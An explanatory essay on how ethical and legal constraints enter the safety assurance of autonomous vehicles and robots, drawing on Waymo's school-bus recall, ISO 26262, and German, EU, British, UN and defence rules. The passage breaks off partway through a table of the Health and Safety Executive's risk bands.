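# Ethical and Legal Constraints in the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems

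## Safety assurance and why autonomy brings ethics and law into it

Safety assurance establishes justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Engineers practise it on aircraft, railways, medical devices and cars. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless vehicle or a care robot, that decides and acts without direct human control. Engineers developed assurance methods for machines with a person in charge. That person had to obey the law, know when to depart from it, stop when conditions became too bad, and answer for any harm, and engineers did not have to write these duties down. Without that person, the duties pass to the machine and to the people who build and run it.

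Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and a fault in them shows how this happens. Drivers there must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The cars had a feature to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, a waiting car would sometimes compute that it was blocking the bus and drive past to get out of the way.

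### From hazard to safety case

Engineers begin by listing hazards, the potential sources of harm. For the taxi, one hazard is driving past a stopped school bus. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that a hazard leads to harm only when the car behaves dangerously, somebody is exposed to that behavior, and nothing averts the outcome.

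Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the probability comes from multiplying along that chain. Take some invented figures. Suppose the taxi wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped buses it meets, a child is in the road on one in 50 of those passes, and the car's sensors and brakes fail to prevent a collision in one in 10,000 of those cases. For each bus encountered, the chance of hitting a child is then

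1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/10,000 = 1/500,000,000.

How much that matters depends on the injury and on how many buses the fleet meets. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. The regulator inferred, partly from that mileage, that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Engineers reduce risk by breaking the chain at some point. They can correct the behaviour, as Waymo did with a software update in November 2025. They can add a means of control, such as a second kind of sensor. They can also cut exposure by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which they designed the system. Waymo narrowed its ODD in spring 2026 because of a different fault that might cause a car to slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road. According to NHTSA, the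 company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy.

No system in use is free of risk, so safety in the engineering sense means that the residual risk is low enough to accept. Somebody has to set that threshold, which is called the acceptance criterion. Nolte and colleagues report that UN and EU approval rules treat risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This is one of several possible criteria. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a proposal for representing risk explicitly in automated driving, it remains an open question which criteria are valid, and settling it will take negotiation across society.

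The last step is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the top-level claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It splits this into a claim about operation inside the defined context and a claim about what happens outside it. To support the first claim, developers must show that they found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with them. Each scenario pairs a situation with a decision, such as the taxi proceeding when a school bus has stopped with its arm out and children are boarding. To support the second, they must show that the system recognises the boundary of the defined context and has a strategy for minimising risk once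 it has crossed it.

### The moral term inside the technical definition

Judging by the main automotive standard, ethics is part of this technical procedure from the start. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines safety through a series of definitions that build on one another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets them out in order.

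| Term | Meaning in ISO 26262 | For the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk | The conclusion the developer hopes to reach |
| Unreasonable risk | Risk that is unacceptable in a certain context under "valid societal moral concepts" | More danger to children around buses than society will accept |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The one-in-500-million chance, weighted by the injury |
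| Harm | Physical injury or damage to persons | A hurt child, but not a traffic citation or a delayed fire engine |
| Hazard | Potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour | Passing the bus, if that departs from the design intent |

Anyone who declares a car safe under this standard has therefore made a moral judgement or adopted someone else's. The definitions include no procedure for identifying society's moral concepts. According to Koopman and Widen, manufacturers in practice rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, reduce it until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk on its own, and then deem the vehicle safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks of unrelated hazards. Controllability is also awkward to rate for an autonomous vehicle, because in a conventional car the driver is expected to keep control.

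Two later standards partly fill the gap. ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without anything breaking, because the specification was incomplete or the technology could not do the task adequately. The school-bus behaviour fits better here than under component failure, since the software ran but mispredicted the bus and then prioritised the wrong consideration. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, covers the risk of the whole system and counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. It also gives those who write the safety case considerable latitude to state what "acceptable" means. Koopman and Widen think none of this goes far enough and would redefine safety as satisfying a set of constraints.

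### What the driver supplied

The standards could be brief about law and ethics because each car had a licensed driver. Koopman and Widen list the driver's tasks as coping with an open world, enforcing the vehicle's operating limits, fitting in with other road users, and respecting legal and ethical constraints.

Obeying the law is the clearest case. Carmakers never had to specify that a car would stop for school buses, because the law put that duty on the driver. Once software drives, a flaw in it is also a potential violation of law and morality, as *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) observed. Waymo's prediction error caused no collisions, but it led to twelve citations that the company knew of.

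Drivers also make exceptions to traffic rules, such as crossing a solid centre line to get around an obstacle or moving out of position to let an ambulance through, and other drivers expect them to. A car that followed the rules rigidly could be hit from behind. Waymo tried to program this sort of consideration with its feature for not impeding priority vehicles, and the school-bus failures came from applying it where the law does not allow it.

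An autonomous car also has to detect when it has left the conditions its designers planned for, known as its operational design domain (ODD). Human drivers don't need a formal definition to slow down or pull over in sudden heavy rain. Detecting such conditions is hard for machine learning because training may not have captured the feature that matters. For example, software may register yellow tape at an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic. Stopping is not always safe either. The San Francisco fire department counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its operations, and in many of them the car had stopped in the way.

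Finally, a driver is accountable for harm. Police can fine a careless driver, victims can sue, and people who know what happened can blame the driver. Hazard analyses included none of this, but it gave the public some reason to tolerate the risks that remained.

### Three gaps with common causes

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers, a clinician, a lawyer and a philosopher, gives the most useful account of what is lost when the driver is removed. It describes three gaps.

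The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Waymo wanted its cars to stay stopped for school buses and not to obstruct buses. Both intentions are sensible, but in a particular situation the software treated them as incompatible and prioritized the wrong one.

The *responsibility gap* is the gap between helping to cause an outcome and deserving blame for it. A person normally deserves blame only if they had enough control over the action and knew enough about what it would lead to. The designers and operators of a learning system may have too little of both.

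An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how control and knowledge can be divided among people who each have only part of them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, covers the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo's update. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The wrong answer came from an assistant who was not driving, and the designers had built the car to act on such answers. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

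The *liability gap* concerns money. Burton and colleagues work it through in English law. If a taxi firm's employee drives negligently and hits a child, the family can sue the driver and also the employer, without having to prove that the employer did anything wrong. This is vicarious liability, and it depends on somebody having committed a legal wrong. Software is not a legal person and cannot commit one, so replacing the driver closes that route. The family may still pursue the manufacturer, but must then prove either a defect or negligence, which is difficult when the behaviour was learned, or changed after the car left the factory. The loss may end up with the victim. (For automated cars in particular, Britain passed a law in 2018 that makes the insurer pay.)

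Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the same three root causes, which they illustrate with a car that drives itself through a city without a backup driver. The first is the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings. City streets hold road users of every size and speed, and their habits will shift as people get used to driverless cars, so engineers cannot describe the environment completely. The second is the complexity of the system itself. A neural network might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian, then give 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, even though a person would see no difference between the two frames. Engineers who use machine learning may not have to specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they do have to show that what the network learned matches what they meant. The third is the transfer of decisions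 from people to the machine. With no driver to take over, the specification has to cover every situation, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

These causes do not contribute equally. The liability gap would exist even for a simple, predictable machine in a quiet car park, because it depends on whether the law recognises a wrongdoer. Complexity widens it by making fault harder to prove. Developers can, however, narrow the semantic gap directly by simplifying the problem. They confine cars to mapped districts, restrict what learned components control, and have the car pull over in uncertain situations, but each measure removes some of the function that people wanted from the car.

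### Quantity, limit and claim

If the driver's duties have to go into the assurance process, they need a form engineers can use. There are broadly three such forms, and the choice among them matters.

Engineers can treat a norm as a *quantity to reduce* by counting breaches, or the harm that follows from them, and pushing the number down. Nolte and colleagues point out that the technical definition of risk already allows this if "harm" includes damage to values such as legality or mobility. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach to traffic law, under which a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low. Quantities allow comparison and compromise, but they also let a gain in one place offset a breach in another. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus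 recall, it also cited a record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If pedestrian injuries had been the only measure, a very good average could have hidden the violations.

A *limit to respect* applies regardless of average performance. "Do not move while the stop arm is out" is a limit, and a good record elsewhere does not justify breaking it. In the invented figures above, the taxi hits a child once in 500 million encounters but breaks the limit once in 1,000. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it detects a clear junction. They argue that even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions and improved net safety, people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in automating a violation of traffic law. One manufacturer had to recall a system that it had programmed to roll through stops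 at up to 5.6 mph. However, limits must be precise, and they can conflict. Waymo in effect ranked two of them, so that staying stopped for the school bus now takes priority over keeping out of its way.

Other parts of a norm are hard to count or to check on the road, such as whether the people at risk could agree to the acceptance criterion, whether the developers looked for the right hazards, and whether the remote assistants are properly trained. Each of these needs a *claim to argue for*, with reasons and evidence that a reviewer can challenge. Hawkins and colleagues leave legal and ethical questions to separate guidance and use the results as acceptance criteria, but their safety case still has a place for an argument that the chosen definition of "sufficiently safe" is acceptable. The risk with claims is that a persuasive argument can rest on weak evidence.

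The same rule can take all three forms. The school-bus rule can be expressed as a rate of illegal passes, a ban on moving while the arm is out, or a claim that the fleet complies with school-bus law wherever it operates. The regulator investigated the claim in 2025, when it set out to examine how Waymo had designed the system to comply. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo stated that the November update addressed the problem. A year later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update had addressed it, because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the fix was complete.

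## The values and legal duties that governments set

Under school-bus law, a car must not move while the bus's stop arm is out. Few of the other demands that governments make of autonomous systems are this definite. Some are values, such as the priority of human life over property. Others are phrases with legal force, such as "careful and competent" and "unreasonable risk", that someone must interpret before engineers can test anything. A few include numbers, such as how sharply a driverless bus should brake while passengers are standing.

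### Germany and the unavoidable crash

Germany's transport ministry asked 14 experts, including lawyers, engineers, philosophers and theologians, to consider the ethical questions of automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led the group. As the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), they wrote 20 rules. The federal cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, Traffic Technology Today reported. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) trace the idea of a positive risk balance to the second rule, which says that no licence is justifiable unless automated driving promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

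The Commission's better-known rules concern crashes. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, a car must damage property rather than injure a person. If it cannot avoid a crash, it must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The Commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A car that swerves away from five people and towards one arguably both offsets victims and reduces injuries. The Commission held that engineers cannot standardise a true choice between one life and another.

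These rules were not binding, but four years later the government put some of them into a bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which parliament passed in May of that year. Under the bill, a driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life ranked highest. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. The bill gives manufacturers no rule for choosing between one victim and five.

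A fairly direct way to check compliance with the ban on weighting is to replace a young pedestrian with an old one in simulation, hold position and speed fixed, and see whether the car's path changes. But a car can treat people unequally without any weighting. If its cameras detect children later than adults, children bear more risk, even though the planning software would still pass the test.

The word "unavoidable" also limits the clause to the last second before a crash, so it covers very little of the risk that ordinary driving distributes all the time. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, gives the example of a car that drives closer to a cyclist, which raises both the chance of a collision and the harm the cyclist can expect.

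The bill is more practical about traffic law. A human driver who finds a lorry blocking the lane may cross a solid line to get round it. Under the bill, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself into a "minimal risk" state, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person, and sends the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. The supervisor need not watch the car continuously but must be able to deactivate it at any time.

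The car also has to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. This is a sensible safeguard against failures like the one in Austin, where a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to the car's question. It might not have helped in that case, because the assistant had answered a factual question rather than specified a manoeuvre, and a car that is uncertain how to interpret a scene is poorly placed to overrule the person it consulted.

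The vehicle's keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, software version and commands received from outside. The keeper must save them whenever the supervisor intervenes and after accidents, near-accidents, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and disruptions to operation. A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), governs approval and operation. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

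### Europe's values and Europe's numbers

In 2020 a European Commission expert group published 20 non-binding recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Besides crashes, they cover privacy, discriminatory service, the auditing of algorithms and compensation for victims. Koopman and Widen single out two on safety. Under Recommendation 1, no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Under Recommendation 5, cars should adapt their behaviour to redress existing inequalities in risk, which might mean leaving cyclists more room than human drivers do now. The group also suggested that governments revise traffic rules and investigate when an automated vehicle may break one.

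The binding text is the European Union's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022 and amended since. Type approval means that a public authority must assess a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. The regulation's rules on crashes repeat the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics almost word for word, and add that the car must not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of those outside. The avoidance strategy must also take account of how vulnerable each road user is. A developer therefore has to treat a pedestrian differently from a person in a lorry, but may not treat an old pedestrian differently from a young one when lives are at stake. The regulation does not define "personal characteristics", and using a wheelchair seems to be both a personal characteristic, which the car must ignore, and a source of vulnerability, which it must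 consider.

The European Union was much more exact about the physics. For example, one provision determines when a vehicle must avoid hitting somebody who cuts in front of it. It uses the time to collision, meaning the number of seconds until impact if neither party changes speed. The vehicle must avoid the collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time to collision is greater than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

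where v is the closing speed, β the deceleration the regulation assumes, ρ the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and τ the time needed to reach full braking. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 m/s² and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If the other vehicle cuts in later than that, the regulation no longer presumes that the car can avoid the crash.

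Hard braking could throw standing passengers to the floor of a driverless bus, so the regulation assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, which raises the threshold to 3.63 seconds. For pedestrians and cyclists, it assumes 6 m/s² even with passengers standing, which lowers the threshold to about 1.55 seconds. The regulation therefore lets the bus brake gently for a car and excuses some of the resulting collisions, but requires it to brake hard for a pedestrian despite the danger to its own passengers. These parameters determine how much weight each group's risk receives, and they are far easier to test than the sentence about not subordinating outsiders' lives.

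Other provisions are just as concrete. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist until late, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. When merging, it must not force traffic with right of way to brake harder than 3 m/s², after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

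The manufacturer sets the criteria for the vehicle's overall safety under the regulation, which says it "shall define the acceptance criteria". A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

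### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is Britain's legal benchmark for judging whether a human driver has driven acceptably. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this benchmark to automated vehicles. Before the government authorises a vehicle, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel "safely and legally" without a driver. In judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires the government to frame this statement with the aim that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

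Choosing a safety benchmark for automated vehicles took years. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which benchmark to use. The Law Commissions concluded that ministers should decide. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

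The current government published a draft statement in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act permits a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the department chose to match that level. It reasoned that this already exceeds the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also argued that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules and delay deployment. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's briefing, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter to a parliamentary committee.

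The draft has ten principles but no numerical target. The department considered requiring autonomous vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected the idea for practical reasons. For some years, British trials will be too small to yield statistically significant results. Collision rates vary by type of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to help a minister who has to authorise a vehicle before it enters service.

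The department therefore defined the standard through behaviour. In six workshops across three locations, members of the public described careful driving by what drivers do, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom by outcomes. They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Two government agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have adapted the examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane keeping, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

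The department then makes a large inference that if each automated vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. A driving test works for people because a person who handles forty minutes of traffic well can usually handle situations that did not come up. That assumption is much weaker for software. Waymo's cars drove well by most measures but still passed stopped school buses, and every car running the same software release had the same fault. The Act's annual review of fleet performance is therefore important, since it may be the first chance to find out whether the department's inference was right.

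Under principle 6, which covers fairness, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department had proposed a separate principle on equality and fairness in an earlier call for evidence, and most respondents supported it. The European expert group's wording was stricter. If automated vehicles halved total injuries but injured 2% more cyclists, they would fail the European recommendation. Whether they would meet the British draft depends on the meaning of "disproportionate", which the draft does not define.

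The department left out explainability, the ability to give reasons for what the vehicle did, and cyber resilience because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle them better. Its tenth principle makes one definition stricter than it first appears by requiring that any data developers use to compare vehicles with human drivers represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places and circumstances. Developers therefore cannot claim success by outperforming a baseline that includes drunk drivers.

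### The UN regulation and American recalls

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved global rules for automated driving. The rules come in two parallel texts because two treaties govern vehicle standards. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members mostly recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles in advance.

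The process continued after the vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a longer timetable for the 1958 text. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It is therefore still a draft in December 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

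The UN texts differ in substance from the EU's formulas. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". It found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. As a general concept, the UN Regulation requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, the same benchmark Britain adopted.

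Manufacturers must run a safety management system that auditors examine, submit a safety case, show that their simulations are credible, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. The drafters relied on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the forum's session report, which is reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries can add detail. China's delegate told the drafting group that its national regulation builds on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions".

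The United States took part in the drafting, but manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A duty to drive like a careful person, at least as the UN has written it, cannot meet that condition the way a brake performance test can. The country has no federal regulation for automated driving systems, and Sidley thinks it "almost certainly" will not copy the UN text into its rules.

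The remaining legal tool is the recall. Federal law defines vehicle safety partly as protection against "unreasonable risk", and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the regulator and fix it. The regulator can also investigate, as it did with Waymo. American law therefore sets precise standards that a car must meet before sale, but relies on a very broad phrase afterwards. This approach can cover failures that nobody foresaw, including traffic violations that hurt no one, but it is of little use until a system has failed on public roads.

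This may change. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) sought public comments on the UN draft, partly to see how the American position on it "could relate to any future domestic actions". It invited views on technical merit, compatibility with existing standards, effects on innovation, and data, but did not list fairness or the treatment of vulnerable road users. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace varying state rules with a clearer federal framework.

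### Robots and other AI products

A robot that carries pallets round a warehouse falls under a different EU law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation includes duties specific to machines that move or learn by themselves. A human supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely, restart it, or send it to a safe position. A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also log interventions and the versions of safety software installed on it, and these records must remain available for five years after each upload.

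A tester could check each of those requirements with a stopwatch, a floor plan or a download. Others are vaguer, like the duties on drivers. Manufacturers must prevent hazards, including psychological stress from interacting with a machine, and a self-evolving machine must, where relevant, respond to people "adequately and appropriately". This last requirement is the hardest in the regulation to test, and it may be the most important one for a care robot that helps someone with dementia out of bed.

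The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Act, unlike ISO 26262, counts violations of rights as harm. Providers must also control the quality of training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it.

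These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The AI Act's high-risk requirements mostly do not apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and farm tractors to their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A driverless taxi in Munich is therefore subject to German road law and EU type approval. The Act's article on human oversight can affect the taxi only if the Commission includes a similar requirement in new vehicle safety rules.

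### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act also excludes military systems, and defence ministries have written their own rules. The main American text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. An operator may exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where and when to activate the weapon and against what kind of target.

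"Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "careful", but the department adds procedural requirements. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works as intended against an adversary who adapts. The department's 2020 ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" has the clearest engineering meaning, which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

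Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Teams must assess ethical risks, and defence organisations must name a senior officer who is accountable for their use of AI. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

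Both texts bind their own governments' staff, and the departments that issued them can rewrite them. An international rule would be harder to change. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing one and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

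### What could count as evidence

The official texts rarely specify what would prove compliance. The last column below suggests evidence that an assessor could reasonably demand.

| Demand | Wording | Legal force in December 2026 | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | As safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (UN Regulation) | Draft; earliest effect end of January 2027 | Drives scored by examiners; simulated hazards; crash record in service |
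| Obeying traffic law | "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation" (European Union) | Binding for type approval | Tests for each local rule; a log of violations |
| Fairness between groups | No "disproportionate increase in risk to any group" (Department for Transport) | Draft; ministers must have regard to the final version | Injuries and near misses by type of road user; detection rates by age, skin tone and mobility aid |
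| Equal worth in a crash | No "weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (European Union) | Binding for type approval; German law has a similar ban | Inspection of the planner's inputs; simulations that change only the person |
| Protecting outsiders | Their lives "shall not be subordinated" to occupants' lives (European Union) | Binding for type approval | Braking and swerving tests in which occupants and bystanders are both at risk |
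| Human oversight | A technical supervisor can deactivate the car at any time (Bundestag) | Binding in Germany | Timed trials, including with a weak radio link; number of cars per supervisor |
| Traceability | Record collisions, emergency manoeuvres and remote requests, with software version (European Union) | Binding for type approval | Data recovered after a crash test; an outsider's reconstruction of a real incident |
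| Judgement over force | "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09) | Binding inside the US Department of Defense | Realistic trials with operators; records of senior reviews |

Legally binding values are not necessarily defined precisely. The ban on subordinating the lives of people outside the vehicle applies to every manufacturer that seeks EU approval, but without the braking figures nobody could say what violates it. Traceability is specified in more detail, with timestamps accurate to a second and a recommended storage capacity of 2,500 entries, enough for about six months.

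### Who fills in a vague standard

Loose wording has advantages. Detailed rules become outdated quickly, and writing them now would require regulators to guess at faults that only experience will reveal. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of "an evolving regulatory framework". A loose text can also fit countries with different legal systems. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals, so a rigid approval test would have been of little use to it.

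Legislatures also have a democratic reason not to fix the details today. Few people have shared a road with driverless cars, so the public has barely encountered the questions those details would settle. The British Act requires the transport secretary to publish an assessment of the fleet every year, which voters and parliament can respond to. The law has long left such details open for human drivers. No statute lists everything a careful driver does, and courts have worked it out case by case.

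The comparison with courts is weaker than it looks, however, because a court judges one driver after the event. As bidt points out, companies must program these principles in advance, and their decisions reach much further than any driver's. For example, they have to choose the following distance, the braking limit and the weight given to a cyclist's safety, and each choice applies to the whole fleet. If the law doesn't settle one of these choices, a developer will, perhaps without noticing that it is a moral question.

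Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that earlier workshops had raised concern about how to derive regulatory, ethical and societal requirements. Participants also doubted that human behaviour is an easy benchmark. Engineers can describe the average behaviour of nuclear plant operators, who are highly trained and follow procedures, but car drivers' behaviour varies with age, experience and country.

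In the British consultation, companies objected to a standard above "careful and competent" because nobody had defined or measured one. The department concedes that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either, so the same objection should also concern supporters of the lower standard.

Adaptability is a good reason to revise standards often, but a much weaker reason to let each applicant interpret them alone, because public bodies can narrow a phrase's meaning without writing the definition into law. The driving examiners' competencies do this for Britain. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model of a competent and careful driver, against which engineers can compare a system's behaviour. For the new UN rules, officials are drafting a guidance document that sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).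 This working group document, which few members of the public will read, may determine much of what "unreasonable risk" means in practice.

Guidance of this kind is most developed for driving skill, where examiners and engineers already had earlier work to build on. It has done little to define fairness. Nobody has published a figure for a "disproportionate" increase in risk, so a developer can choose the groups, baseline and period that make its fleet look best. The European Commission's October 2026 proposals to amend the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would set objective, measurable criteria for reportable incidents. They also include confidentiality rules for the monitoring data, so regulators may learn more exactly how manufacturers have interpreted the standard, but outsiders would still be unable to check.

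## How much risk is acceptable, and which limits apply whatever the total

A developer cannot tell from a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" when a system is safe enough. There are two established ways to decide. Under British safety law, an employer must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Carmakers usually compare the machine with human drivers and stop once it does less harm than they do. Both methods are based mostly on total risk, and their critics want some limits that apply however low that total is.

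### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule that risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. One judge weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, still bases its guidance on this case. Employers owe the duty to reduce risk to the public as well as to their own staff.

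HSE also sorts risks into bands. The figures below are from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and give one person's chance of dying from an activity in a year.

| Band | Annual risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
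| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | People may run the risk for the sake of the benefits if they keep it ALARP and review it |
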